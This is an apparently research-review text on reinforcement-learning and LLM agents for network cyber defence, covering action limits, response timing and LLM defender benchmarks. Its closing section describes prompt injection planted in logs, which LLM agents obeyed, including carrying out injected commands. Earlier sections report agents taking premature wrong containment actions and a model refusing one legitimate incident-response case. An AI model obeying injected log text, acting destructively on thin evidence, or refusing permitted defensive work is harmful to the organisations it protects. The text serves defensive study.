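Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) applied the double-oracle method to cyber defence in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*. They sped up training with reward shaping, which gives an agent extra reward for intermediate progress without changing which policy is best. They also let several training methods supply new policies in each round, an extension called multiple response oracles.

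*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for this approach, which the defence company BAE Systems developed for the British research programme. The defender switches among several policies according to the equilibrium probabilities. Exploitability here measures only what the attacker gains by switching to the best response that training can find. It fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2. In PrimAITE, where the attacker was trained with an evolutionary method, it fell by 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

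The negative figure of −12.50 means that training failed to find an attacker as good as the ones already in the set. A true best response can't do worse than the attacker's existing strategy, because the attacker could keep using it. The defender may have been very strong, or the search for a better attacker may have been too weak, so the result is weaker evidence than Miles's description of it as "red unable to win" suggests.

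*CyGym*, by Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), uses the method in a simulation of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. The equilibrium strategies tended to beat simple rules for both the attacker and the defender. The defender knows how likely various exploits are but not which unknown weaknesses, or "zero-days", this attacker can use, so it has to prepare for many possibilities instead of a fixed list.

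The same researchers extended the work to networks of up to 10,000 devices with MetaDOAR, which considers only a few promising devices at each step. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026), MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff at all five network sizes. Its payoff per device was 0.140 with 1,000 devices, compared with 0.070 for the original method, and 0.010 with 10,000 devices, compared with 0.006. Each result comes from only two training runs. The reported payoff also appears to average the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so the results show that MetaDOAR can find stronger strategies on large networks, but not that it made those networks safer.

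### Checking the inputs

A defender can also check whether its observations make sense before acting on them. Han and colleagues' 2019 paper mentions a method that predicts the next image from earlier ones and treats a large mismatch as a sign of tampering. A network defender could similarly treat a reading as suspect if it shows a compromised machine as clean when nobody has restored it.

A defender can also use the network's structure to check reports of compromised machines. In both of Han and colleagues' studies, the intruder could spread only between connected machines, so a report of a compromised machine whose neighbours all appeared clean should have raised suspicion. However, the detector missed 10% of compromised machines, and a neighbour that appeared clean might have been one of them. An attacker who knew of this check would place false alarms next to machines that really were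 compromised.

Consistency checks are of little use when an attacker misleads the policy with real events. If the intruder actually makes the suspicious connections, the data from every sensor will match. Designers also have to decide what happens after a failed check. If the agent stops acting whenever its data look wrong, an intruder can disable it by making them look wrong. Falling back on a simple script would keep some protection, but the intruder might trigger the check on purpose because the script is easier to beat.

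### Limiting what the agent may do

Action limits restrict the damage a misled agent can cause. A separate program removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, however highly the agent rates them. It might cap the number of machines the agent can isolate at once, or prevent it from shutting down the computer that controls a vehicle's brakes.

In the earlier network of 20,000 machines, the intruder's false alerts left 289 machines with two alerts each, of which only 81 were compromised. Isolating all 289 caused a net harm of about 1,350 units. If the agent could isolate only 20 and picked them at random, the net harm would average about 94 units and could never exceed 200. But in a real outbreak without false alerts, the same limit would prevent only about 146 units of harm, compared with about 650 if the agent isolated all 89 suspicious machines.

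The best limit on the agent's actions depends on how likely each situation is and on whether the agent can get more evidence before exceeding the limit. An attacker who knows the limit may use it up with false alerts before the real attack, or hide on a machine that the agent is not allowed to isolate. Less disruptive actions, such as blocking one connection, can have looser limits because a mistake does less harm.

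A fixed cap works even if every observation is false, as long as the attacker cannot change the program that enforces it. A conditional rule is easier to defeat because it depends on those observations. For example, if the water-tank defender had a rule against resetting a controller while its tank is filling, an attacker who falsified the water level could make the agent break that rule or keep it from making a necessary reset. The support for action limits comes more from calculations like these than from experiments with adaptive attackers.

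### Attackers who know the defence

A countermeasure can look effective because the attacker has not adjusted to it. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their surroundings, cites earlier work in which apparent robustness depended strongly on how researchers tested it. KEEP's very different results against the PPO attacker and Trident showed the same problem in cyber defence.

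To test a defence properly, researchers should fix the complete system, including its checks and limits, and then train new attackers against it. They should do the same with an undefended agent for comparison. It also helps to include a kind of attacker that wasn't used in training, because a double-oracle defender may have learned to exploit the weaknesses of one training method.

In a test, the attacker should know how the defence works but not its random choices. In the double-oracle example, an attacker who has only the two old policies cannot push protection from the first mix of defenders below 60%, even by learning the 40–60 probabilities. If the same attacker can tell which defender is active, they can use Attacker 2 against Defender 1 and Attacker 1 against Defender 2, which reduces protection to 36%. A realistic test should therefore give the attacker enough time to probe the network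 and work out which policy is running.

Even a thorough test covers only the attacks it includes. The double-oracle method finds the best strategies within a simulator, so it leaves out any technique that a real intruder might use but the simulator lacks. CyGym's hidden exploits reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they come from a set that the designers provided. Miles notes that military defenders are especially likely to face novel attacks, and that poor connections and safety rules may prevent retraining in the field.

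Training against many opponents may teach a defender general tactics, such as protecting the routes that every intruder needs. Miles reports that defenders trained on more network layouts did better on unfamiliar ones, but this does not show that they would cope with unfamiliar attacks. Researchers could test that by excluding a whole family of attacks, such as those that use stolen passwords, from training and introducing it only in the final evaluation.

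## What does acting in real time require?

To act in real time, an agent has to respond before a deadline that depends on the attack and on the system it defends. An agent on a fast-moving car may have less than a second to keep malware away from the brakes. An agent on an office network can take 20 seconds to isolate a laptop and still be in time if the intruder needs half an hour to reach another machine. Consulting a second sensor or checking an observation for tampering makes an agent harder to fool, but it also gives the intruder more time.

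### Where the time goes

A neural network's choice of action is only a small part of a response. In the Swedish test on 37 virtual machines, Nyberg and colleagues ran monitoring software on almost every machine, which compared log entries with a large set of rules and sent any matches to a central database. Another program translated the matches into the agent's model of the network, and the policy picked an action. The monitoring software then received the order and switched off a machine or added a blocking rule to the firewall.

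The table divides two responses into six stages, with invented but plausible times.

| Stage | What happens | Automatic block | Restoration with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Sensors send their records to the agent | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Detecting | Rules or models turn the records into an alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Deciding | The policy picks a response | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
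| Authorising | A person approves the response, if necessary | None | 10 minutes |
| Executing | The network carries out the order | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Confirming | The agent checks that the response worked | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | | 36 seconds | 15 minutes 50 seconds |

A policy that decided ten times faster would save nine thousandths of a second in either case. Collecting data more often would speed up the automatic block far more. The water-tank defender worked in 30-second steps, so it would see a randomly timed event 15 seconds late on average. Approving some responses in advance and keeping a clean spare machine ready would save the most time in the restoration. A faster model matters more when the agent plans many steps ahead or uses a language model, since deciding may then take longer than everything else.

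Changes to the defence may also need approval. Saxton (2026) argues in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* that a new detection rule in government takes weeks to go live because a change board has to approve it. This is one practitioner's view, not a measurement, but improving the agent's software would not shorten that wait.

Confirming that an action worked is easy to leave out because the command has already run. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used the company's models, describes an attacker who tampered with a victim's backups. Restoring from them would have let the attacker back in, so an agent that stopped checking once the restoration finished would have missed the new infection.

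### What a delay costs

Suppose an intrusion starts on one machine and the number of compromised machines doubles every ten minutes. A defender that contains it after 30 minutes faces eight compromised machines, while one that contains it after one minute faces about one. Halving the 30-minute delay would leave about three compromised machines, but halving the one-minute delay would make almost no difference, so there is little reason to accept more mistakes to save 30 seconds.

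If the number of compromised machines instead doubles every 30 seconds, a one-minute delay leaves four of them, and a 15-minute delay would be long enough for the malware to fill almost any network.

A defender that starts late may also be unable to catch up. If it restores one machine at a time and each takes five minutes, it can clean two in ten minutes. In that time, the attacker would spread from eight compromised machines to about eight more. At these rates, the defender falls behind if more than about three machines are compromised when it starts. It should therefore first isolate every machine it suspects, which takes seconds, and then restore them.

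### How fast intruders move

Security companies measure intruders' speed in several ways. The figures below come from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) and *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), Anthropic's report, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, which covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

| What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
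| Breakout time, from first access to moving onto another system | Average of 29 minutes for criminals in 2025; fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Hand-off time, from one group's break-in to a second group gaining access | Median of 22 seconds in 2025; over eight hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
| From taking over an account to stealing data | Under five minutes in one case | CrowdStrike |
| From a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About three hours in one case | Anthropic |
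| Dwell time, from break-in to discovery | Median of 14 days in 2025; 122 days for espionage | Kutscher |

Breakout time matters most for isolation, because after a breakout the defender has to find at least two machines. CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average breakout time of about 48 minutes that year. A person who is already watching might respond within 29 minutes, but nobody could read an alert, understand it and approve a response within 27 seconds. In the example above, the automatic block takes effect after 21 seconds, which would only just beat the fastest intruder, and only if the first access set off an alert.

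The 22-second median measures how quickly one group hands access to another, not how soon the second group causes damage. Kutscher explains that the hand-off is short because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware or connections during the original break-in. The median probably describes a limited set of intrusions, since Mandiant says only that hand-offs "sometimes" take less than 30 seconds. Even so, an alert about minor malware can no longer wait in a queue for hours, and Kutscher advises defenders to treat such alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion.

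Anthropic's three-hour case covers much more of the attack than these shorter times do. AI can also remove the delays that human attackers introduce. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a system that moved from reconnaissance to break-in to data theft with little human involvement.

The dwell times show that detection is often the longest delay. When an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, it makes little difference whether the defender then takes ten minutes or ten milliseconds to decide. Detection is also hard because intruders often use valid passwords and approved connections instead of malware. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware. All these companies sell security or AI services and see only some intrusions, so their figures are better as examples of what a defender may face than as estimates for a particular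 network.

### From events to steps

Logins, alerts and connections can happen at any moment, but a reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. The simplest solution is to collect events for a fixed time, say 30 seconds, and give them to the agent together. Unless the data include the time of each event, the agent can't tell whether a suspicious login came before or after a file changed.

Shorter steps reduce the delay but increase the number of steps the agent must plan over. The two-hour attack in the Swedish test would last 240 half-minute steps or 7,200 one-second steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent gives most of the weight to rewards in roughly the next 100 steps. That is 50 minutes with half-minute steps but less than two minutes with one-second steps, so shortening the steps without raising the discount factor makes the agent plan less far ahead.

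Because actions vary in length, an agent can discount rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of steps. With a factor of 0.999 per second, a reward after a one-second block keeps 99.9% of its value, while one after a five-minute restoration keeps 74%. Hicks and colleagues recommend training environments in which actions overlap and their effects take varying amounts of time to appear. They name R3ACE as a good example. It works in continuous time and responds to events as they occur, though its developers have shown it only on a very small problem.

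An agent that responds to every event does not have to wait for the next step. But an intruder can keep it busy by producing a stream of harmless events, so the agent needs a way to group events or handle the serious ones first.

### When one order interrupts another

An agent may try to block one machine's traffic while it is still restoring another. CAGE 4's simulator silently discards the second order, but a real system could queue it, cancel the first, or run both.

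- A queued order may be out of date when it runs. The agent could isolate a machine that an administrator has cleaned in the meantime.
- Cancelling a restoration halfway may leave a machine that does not start.
- Two orders that run together may conflict, for example if a traffic block cuts a machine off from the server that holds its clean copy.

A sensible design would give each order an expiry time and check again, just before the order runs, that it is still needed. The agent also has to keep track of which orders are unfinished. In the design Kott describes, the agent adjusts its plan if an order's status is anything other than "done".

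Orders can also delay each other when they share equipment. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, study networks of small connected devices in which one central controller installs every blocking rule. In their model, the number of waiting requests changes at each step as follows:

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + new requests − requests the controller can handle).

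Suppose the controller handles 100 requests per second, while the attack and the defence together produce 120. After 30 seconds, 600 requests are waiting, so a new blocking rule needs six seconds to take effect. An agent that doesn't know about the backlog will see the attack continue and may issue more blocking rules, which lengthens the delay. Jamshidi and colleagues therefore let the agents observe the backlog, and forbid the most demanding actions when it gets too long.

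### Small computers and weak radio links

A vehicle's computer may already be running navigation or engine control, so the agent has to share the processor without delaying those tasks. The agent's worst response time matters more than its average. If it misses its deadline in 1% of decisions and the misses are independent, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one deadline in an attack that requires 60 decisions.

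Sending data elsewhere for analysis may take too long. A 9,600-bit-per-second radio link takes about 14 minutes to send one megabyte of logs, but less than a second to send a one-kilobyte summary. The agent therefore has to decide on board what to send, and a summary may leave out a record that an analyst would need to see that the agent was wrong.

The link may also fail during an attack, so the agent's owners must decide before the mission which actions it may take alone and how long it should wait for an answer. If the wait is fixed, an intruder who jams the radio can be sure of that much time. A shorter wait for fast attacks would give the intruder less time.

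### Robustness takes time

Protecting an agent from attack can make it too slow to meet a deadline. Randomised smoothing, for example, runs the policy on many noisy copies of an observation and chooses the most common action. If each of 1,000 copies takes two milliseconds and the computer runs them one after another, the decision takes two seconds. That delay is acceptable for an office laptop but not for a car's brakes. A graphics processor could run many copies at once, if the car has one and enough power for it.

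Using 100 copies would cut the time to 0.2 seconds but weaken the guarantee. Even when all the votes agree, a smaller sample leaves more doubt about how the policy would vote on other copies. With noise of 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes guarantee the choice against changes of up to about 0.62, while 100 guarantee it only up to about 0.38.

Waiting for a second sensor also gives an intruder time to do damage. In the earlier example of a laptop with an 18% chance of compromise, a second check was worthwhile unless the delay would let an intruder do more than about 3.4 units of damage. The agent can therefore wait almost seven minutes if an intruder does half a unit of damage per minute, but only about 20 seconds at ten units per minute. It should wait for the second check during a slow intrusion and act on weaker evidence during a fast one. An attacker who knows this may fake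 a fast attack to make the agent skip the check.

### Fast rules and slow reasoning

The usual compromise is to take a quick, reversible action first and then decide what else to do. A fast layer might block a machine's new connections for one minute as soon as an alert arrives. A slower layer then checks other sensors, compares possible plans or asks a person before lifting the block, extending it or isolating the machine completely.

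A temporary action needs less evidence because a mistake does less harm. In the earlier example, isolating the busy server required about a 53% chance that it was compromised. Suppose a one-minute block does 0.5 units of harm if the server is healthy and prevents 4.5 units if it is compromised. The threshold then falls to 10%, so a single alert that indicates an 18% chance of compromise justifies the block but not full isolation.

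Jamshidi and colleagues divide the work differently. Their fast layer is a set of trained PPO agents, one for each network switch, that choose the actions. The slow layer is a group of language models that can change the rules the fast agents must follow but never choose actions themselves. One model looks for failures in recent records, another writes a proposed rule change, a third designs stress tests for it, and a fourth approves or rejects it. If the change fails the tests, the old rules stay in force.

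After up to five rounds of changes, the share of test runs with a catastrophic overload of the controller fell from 11.6% to 2.3%, without retraining the fast agents. This suggests that a slow layer can correct recurring harmful behaviour in a fast one. However, it cannot correct a mistake before the damage happens, and the tests protect only against the kinds of attack they include.

An attacker can exploit the fast layer because it reacts to weak evidence. If one false alert blocks a server for a minute, a false alert every minute keeps it blocked, and the action is no longer reversible in practice. An attacker could also trigger 200 blocks at once. If the slow layer needs two minutes to review each one, the last review will finish more than six and a half hours later. Blocks that expire before review would let a real intruder through, while blocks that stay until review would keep healthy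 machines offline.

The defender can limit how often the fast layer blocks the same machine, pass repeated alerts straight to the slow layer, and review blocks in order of the harm they cause. An intruder may still stay just below the level that triggers the fast rules, so the slow layer should also look for intrusions that the fast layer missed.

### Attackers have deadlines too

An attack on a policy fails if the false observation arrives after the agent has acted. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied this problem in Atari games and simulated robots. Pong produces 60 images per second, or one about every 17 milliseconds. The agent needs part of that time to respond, which leaves the attacker about 16 milliseconds to alter each image.

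One existing attack took five to seven seconds to compute its changes, so the attacker would have had to stop the game or let many images pass unchanged. A faster attack took about two milliseconds or less, but it also had to alter earlier images, which the agent had already stored in memory.

Tekgul and Marchal did the slow work before the attack. They recorded an agent playing one game, copied its neural network, and computed a single pattern of small changes that misled the copy in most situations. In Pong, this took from about 11 seconds to over two minutes, depending on the agent and the version of the attack. Adding the finished pattern to a new image took only 0.027 milliseconds. In three games, with changes of at most 1% of the brightness range, the patterns destroyed the performance of almost every agent.

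They also tested the policy regularisation that Zhang and colleagues developed, which trains an agent to act almost the same when its input changes slightly. In Pong, the protected agent kept its perfect score of 21 when the changes were limited to 1%, but its score fell to about −21, the worst possible, when the limit was 2%. A defence can therefore work well against attacks up to the size its designers expected and fail completely against slightly larger ones.

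The attacker in the experiment had full knowledge of the policy and could alter every image. A network intruder would rarely have either advantage, so the exact times are a poor guide to cyber defence. But attacks on networks can also be prepared in advance. Trident's language models, for example, wrote their attack programs before each run. Defenders can likewise work out responses to likely attacks beforehand, so that in an emergency they only have to choose quickly between them.

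### Learning during operation

An agent that learns while it works can adjust to new attack methods, but attackers can poison what it learns, as Han and colleagues' experiments showed. A policy frozen after training avoids this danger but becomes less suitable as attackers and networks change.

Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. The agents changed and rebuilt any detected malware until the products no longer recognised it. A defender that relies on recognising known malware could therefore become outdated within a single campaign. One that responds to behaviour, such as a login with a decoy password, should stay effective for longer because the intruder would have to change more than the malware.

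Learning during operation may also be too slow to help. An agent that acts every half minute gets 60 steps of experience from a 30-minute attack, while Meijer trained a defender for four million steps in a simulator. A neural network is unlikely to learn a better strategy from a few minutes of real attack, and it may learn a false one.

An agent with a frozen policy can still respond to new evidence. Its estimate of which machines are compromised changes with every observation, while the rule that turns estimates into actions stays the same. The owners can also let the agent update a list of hostile addresses or switch between policies they have already tested. Each of these gives an attacker something to manipulate, but much less than if the whole policy could change.

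For most networks, the better choice is probably to freeze the policy during operation, record what happens, and retrain a copy elsewhere. The owners can then test the copy against old and new attacks before installing it, and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse. They still have to check the records for poisoning, since an intruder may have planted false events to corrupt the retraining. They also have to install the new version quickly, because a change board that takes weeks to approve it would remove much of the benefit.

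An attacker may try to stop the update. Some of the espionage group's malware blocked security updates on the victim's machine, and a vehicle without a radio link cannot receive them. Owners could limit what an agent may do when its policy gets too old, but an intruder could then weaken the defence by keeping the agent out of date.

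## Do large language models make better defenders?

Retraining a policy takes time that a defender may not have. A large language model (LLM) agent can start work on an unfamiliar network without training there, because it uses a general-purpose model that reads text and calls tools. In recent tests, LLM agents found traces of attacks that an ordinary scanner missed. But they are slow, they often act on too little evidence, and an attacker may be able to mislead them by writing text that they read.

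### How an LLM agent defends

Suppose a monitoring tool reports a suspicious login on a payroll server. An LLM agent receives the alert as text, along with written instructions and a list of tools it may call. It might search the logs for other logins by the same account, read the results, then search for programs that started after the suspicious login. After several rounds it picks a response, such as isolating the server, and writes down its reasons. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) contrasts this cycle of gathering evidence, planning, acting and revising with fixed playbooks.

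An analyst can check a large language model's written reasons for an action against the logs, which is impossible with a policy that outputs only the action. However, the explanation is also model output and may not describe what determined the choice.

| | Reinforcement-learning agent | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Almost none before training | General knowledge of software, attacks and security practice |
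| New network | Often needs retraining, though some graph-based designs adapt | Can start at once if someone describes the network and the possible actions in text |
| Time per decision | Usually a small fraction of a second | A second or more, and minutes for a long investigation |
| Cost | Mostly in training | Mostly in use, since every call to the model costs money or computing time |
| Predictability | The policy stays the same, but its habits are hard to inspect | Small changes in the instructions can change its behaviour, and it may misread its input |

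### LLM agents in CAGE 4

Castro, Campbell and colleagues put LLM agents into CAGE 4 in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). A program turned each blue agent's observation into text that gave the mission phase, the result of the last action and any suspicious activity. The model replied with an action and a reason. Its instructions described a cybersecurity expert defending a network and did not mention a simulation or a score. The agents shared information through CAGE 4's eight-bit messages. Five bits showed which agents' areas the attacks seemed to come from, two showed how serious the sender's situation was, and one showed whether the sender was busy.

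A team of GPT-4o-mini agents, which used a small model from 2024, scored an average of −2,547 against several attackers. A team of KEEP agents, which the researchers had trained to use the messages, averaged −493. The LLM team also took 4,705 seconds, or roughly one to two seconds per decision, compared with 45 seconds for the KEEP team.

Against an attacker focused on disrupting services, the LLM team scored worse than no defence. Castro and colleagues object that the reward measures lost service but not how much of the network the attacker controls. This is a fair criticism of CAGE 4, but a defence that disrupts users more than the attack does is still a poor way to make a network resilient.

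In a mixed team, one LLM agent guarded the three headquarters subnets and four KEEP agents guarded the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini scored best among the models in this role but was the slowest. It mostly set up decoys and analysed machines. It avoided restoring them, perhaps because its instructions warned that restoring disrupts users. It sometimes confused one agent's message with another's or changed the meaning of an action. The instructions left out the option of sleeping while busy, so the simulator probably discarded some of its orders.

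The wording of the instructions seemed to affect scores a great deal. GPT-4o-mini's average score ranged from −2,888 to −3,810 across three versions, and the version that was worst for GPT-4o-mini was best for another model, o1-mini. Each experiment had only two runs, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

### Combining LLMs with learned policies

LLMs did much better in a newer study. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, divided the defender's job in the CyberWheel simulator between a planner and an executor. Every five steps, the planner chose a subnet to defend. At each step, the executor isolated a machine in that subnet, placed a decoy or did nothing. The researchers trained new reinforcement-learning policies for each size of network, but used the LLMs unchanged.

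The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The first figure in each cell is the share of steps in which the attacker spread to another machine, and the second is the share in which it disrupted its target.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policies for both | 5.32% / 1.22% | 14.88% / 5.10% | 17.95% / 15.20% |
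| LLM planner, learned executor | 7.15% / 16.45% | 11.95% / 3.20% | 11.75% / 9.25% |
| LLM for both | 1.15% / 0.10% | 1.40% / 0.05% | 1.00% / 0.00% |

An LLM planner helped little, and on the smallest network the attacker disrupted its target far more often. On the largest network, planners with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters gave identical results, which suggests that the learned executor limited performance. Even when a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity handled both planning and execution on that network, the attacker still spread in 14.45% of steps.

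These figures count only the attacker's successes, so an agent that isolated every machine would do very well. Doppalapudi and colleagues do not report how many healthy machines the LLMs cut off. The learned policies they tested also did badly on large networks, and a better design might have narrowed the gap with the LLMs. The study used one random seed and a scripted attacker, which may have hidden the LLMs' weaknesses.

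Other hybrids, such as Jamshidi and colleagues' two-layer defence, do not use the LLM for individual decisions. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), an LLM uses recent failures in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 to recommend actions for particular machines, such as analysing or restoring them. The advice changes a PPO agent's rewards, but the agent still chooses among all available actions. Advice expires so that the agent does not keep learning from outdated judgments. Rewards are used only during training, so the finished policy should be able to act quickly without the LLM.

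### Sorting alerts, containing intruders and cleaning up

An LLM's ability to read helps little in simulators like CAGE 4, because their observations are already simple. Tests with logs and files suit LLMs better.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. An attack had caused 225 of them. For each alert, the agent had to search the logs and then either dismiss it or pass it to an analyst. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

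The researchers then built AIDA, which uses separate agents to plan the investigation, search the logs, challenge the proposed decision and judge the dispute. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. With the same underlying model, AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

A simple script could have done slightly better on this test. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so forwarding only the alerts from those rules would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody would know before the attack which rules to choose, and AIDA clearly avoided mistakes that the other designs made. But the result is weak evidence that AIDA can separate attacks from harmless events that set off the same rule.

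Agents that can respond to attacks tend to act too soon. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 in 40 simulated incidents each, where they could isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate and first acted after about four of the 15 available steps. Across models, only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions came after the agent had checked trusted evidence about the target.

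The models behaved as if isolating a healthy machine did very little harm, which would make the threshold C/(C + L) low. Their instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged them to act. All six models now on the OpenSec leaderboard likewise identify the real threat when they act.

Cleaning up after an attack is harder than detecting it. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised cloud machines, along with alerts from a security product. Most of the attacker's actions had raised no alert. The models had to report what had happened and write a plan to repair the machine. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. Opus 4.5, two releases earlier, scored 69.5% and 56.4%.

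The models were much better than a traditional scanner at finding changes that would let an intruder keep access after a reboot or a clean-up. The scanner scored 2.1% and Opus 4.7 scored 67.8%. But all 23 models did worse at planning than at detection. They often removed the visible malware but left out later steps, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business service still worked. No model fully solved any of the ten cases.

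Opus 4.7 also refused to work on a machine infected by a worm, and its averages exclude that case. An organisation that relied on this model would have had no defender for that incident. Three LLMs, including Opus 4.7, graded the reports, and nobody carried out the models' plans as part of the scoring.

Turing (2026), an AI company, tested newer models on 200 security tasks in August. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average pass rate, 31.5%. Only 12 tasks concerned forensics and incident response, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how well the models do that work. Models have improved quickly, and the exact scores in all these tests are probably out of date.

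### Rehearsing an attack to harden a network

An LLM's slowness matters less between attacks. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to find network changes that would disrupt an attack the network has already suffered. One agent proposes a change, a second turns it into commands, and a third checks the commands and can send them back for up to five rounds of revision. The system applies the commands to an emulated network that runs real firewall, switch and router software, then replays the attack.

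A change succeeds if fewer of the attack's steps work and the compromised machine can still reach both another local machine and a website. The researchers tried 1,782 changes on three networks against four attacks, including ransomware and data theft. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini.

| Design | Successful changes | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt | Cost per successful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
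| Single agent | 10.7% | $0.09 | 60 seconds | $0.84 |
| Separate agents, no revision | 38.6% | $0.22 | 96 seconds | $0.57 |
| Separate agents with revision | 46.7% | $0.47 | 124 seconds | $1.01 |

The last column shows the cost per successful change, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Splitting the work lowered this cost, while the rounds of revision nearly doubled it. A dollar is still trivial compared with the cost of an expert's time, so the higher success rate is probably worth paying for.

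Changes that hardened individual machines, such as removing permission to run a program the attacker had used, succeeded 63.3% of the time. Traffic filters on firewalls and routers succeeded only 5.8% of the time. The failed filters often looked correct but were in the wrong part of the network, or came after a rule that had already let the traffic through. Combining the changes that worked cut the share of successful attack steps by about 52 percentage points, and changes after the fourth added little.

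The attack stayed the same in every replay, and Frydman and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt. Blocking one program may stop the recorded attack, while a live intruder would use another. A change also counts as a success if it stops a single step, even when the attacker still reaches the goal. The two connection tests could miss damage to, say, a payroll program. It therefore makes sense that engineers review COHORT's changes before anyone applies them to a real network.

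### The UK government's trial

The UK government has used advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations scanned their public code. The sessions produced 407 findings, including critical flaws that could have exposed data or let outsiders run their own programs. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses.

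The teams spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses found and had protected against them. The teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence and having experts check anything important. One team used six agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. AIDA and COHORT also did better by dividing the work.

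A smaller trial shows that staff time can be a large part of the expense. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a separate copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. Scanning the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to filter out many reports that exaggerated the danger. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, although a more advanced one detected some of it.

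Both trials concerned prevention, so they are good evidence that LLMs can find weaknesses cheaply, but not that LLMs can manage an intrusion. Attackers can use similar models to search public code, so it is important to fix the flaws quickly. The Coordination Centre notes that findings still had to go through the usual software repair process.

### When the attacker writes the log

Attackers write part of the logs that an LLM agent reads. When someone requests a web page or tries to log in, the server may record the requested address or the username. An attacker can put instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker needs no prior access and only has to send traffic that the defender will log. A learned policy that receives only numbers cannot follow such instructions, though an attacker can still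 mislead it with ordinary actions.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on artificial logs containing four kinds of injection. The model had to label events, summarise them or recommend a response. Without protection, injections succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%, and also limiting its answers to fixed choices reduced it to 11.8%.

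Results varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. Text that imitated the log's own structure spoiled 96% of summaries without protection and 38% with fixed choices. Most of the spoiled summaries left out the attack or played it down rather than calling the event harmless, and a human reader could easily miss such errors.

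A success rate of 11.8% is still high if the attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 71%. The chance is probably lower if the attempts use similar text, because the model tends to react to them in the same way.

Barnes found a similar pattern in the four newer models. They used content from the injected text in a forbidden way in 0–7% of cases when the injection was obvious, and in 15–25% when the text fitted the incident. Their better resistance to crude attacks therefore gives little protection against a careful attacker.

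The danger grows when an agent can run commands. *LogJack* (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. Llama 3.3 70B carried out commands injected into the logs in 86.2% of trials in which it could act, and filters from three large cloud companies failed to detect them. The same model defended CyberWheel's networks well, but there it received prepared descriptions of alerts and could only isolate machines, place decoys or wait. An attacker would have had far less opportunity to inject instructions or do harm with them.

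Filtering out suspicious text can also remove evidence. A strange web address in a log may be part of an injection, but other security tools may need that address to find the intruder elsewhere. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) therefore protects each task differently. It removes suspicious instructions before the model writes a summary, but keeps addresses and similar clues when the task is to collect them. It also adds fixed rules for rating an alert's severity, which override the model when the evidence shows, for example, misuse of a powerful account.

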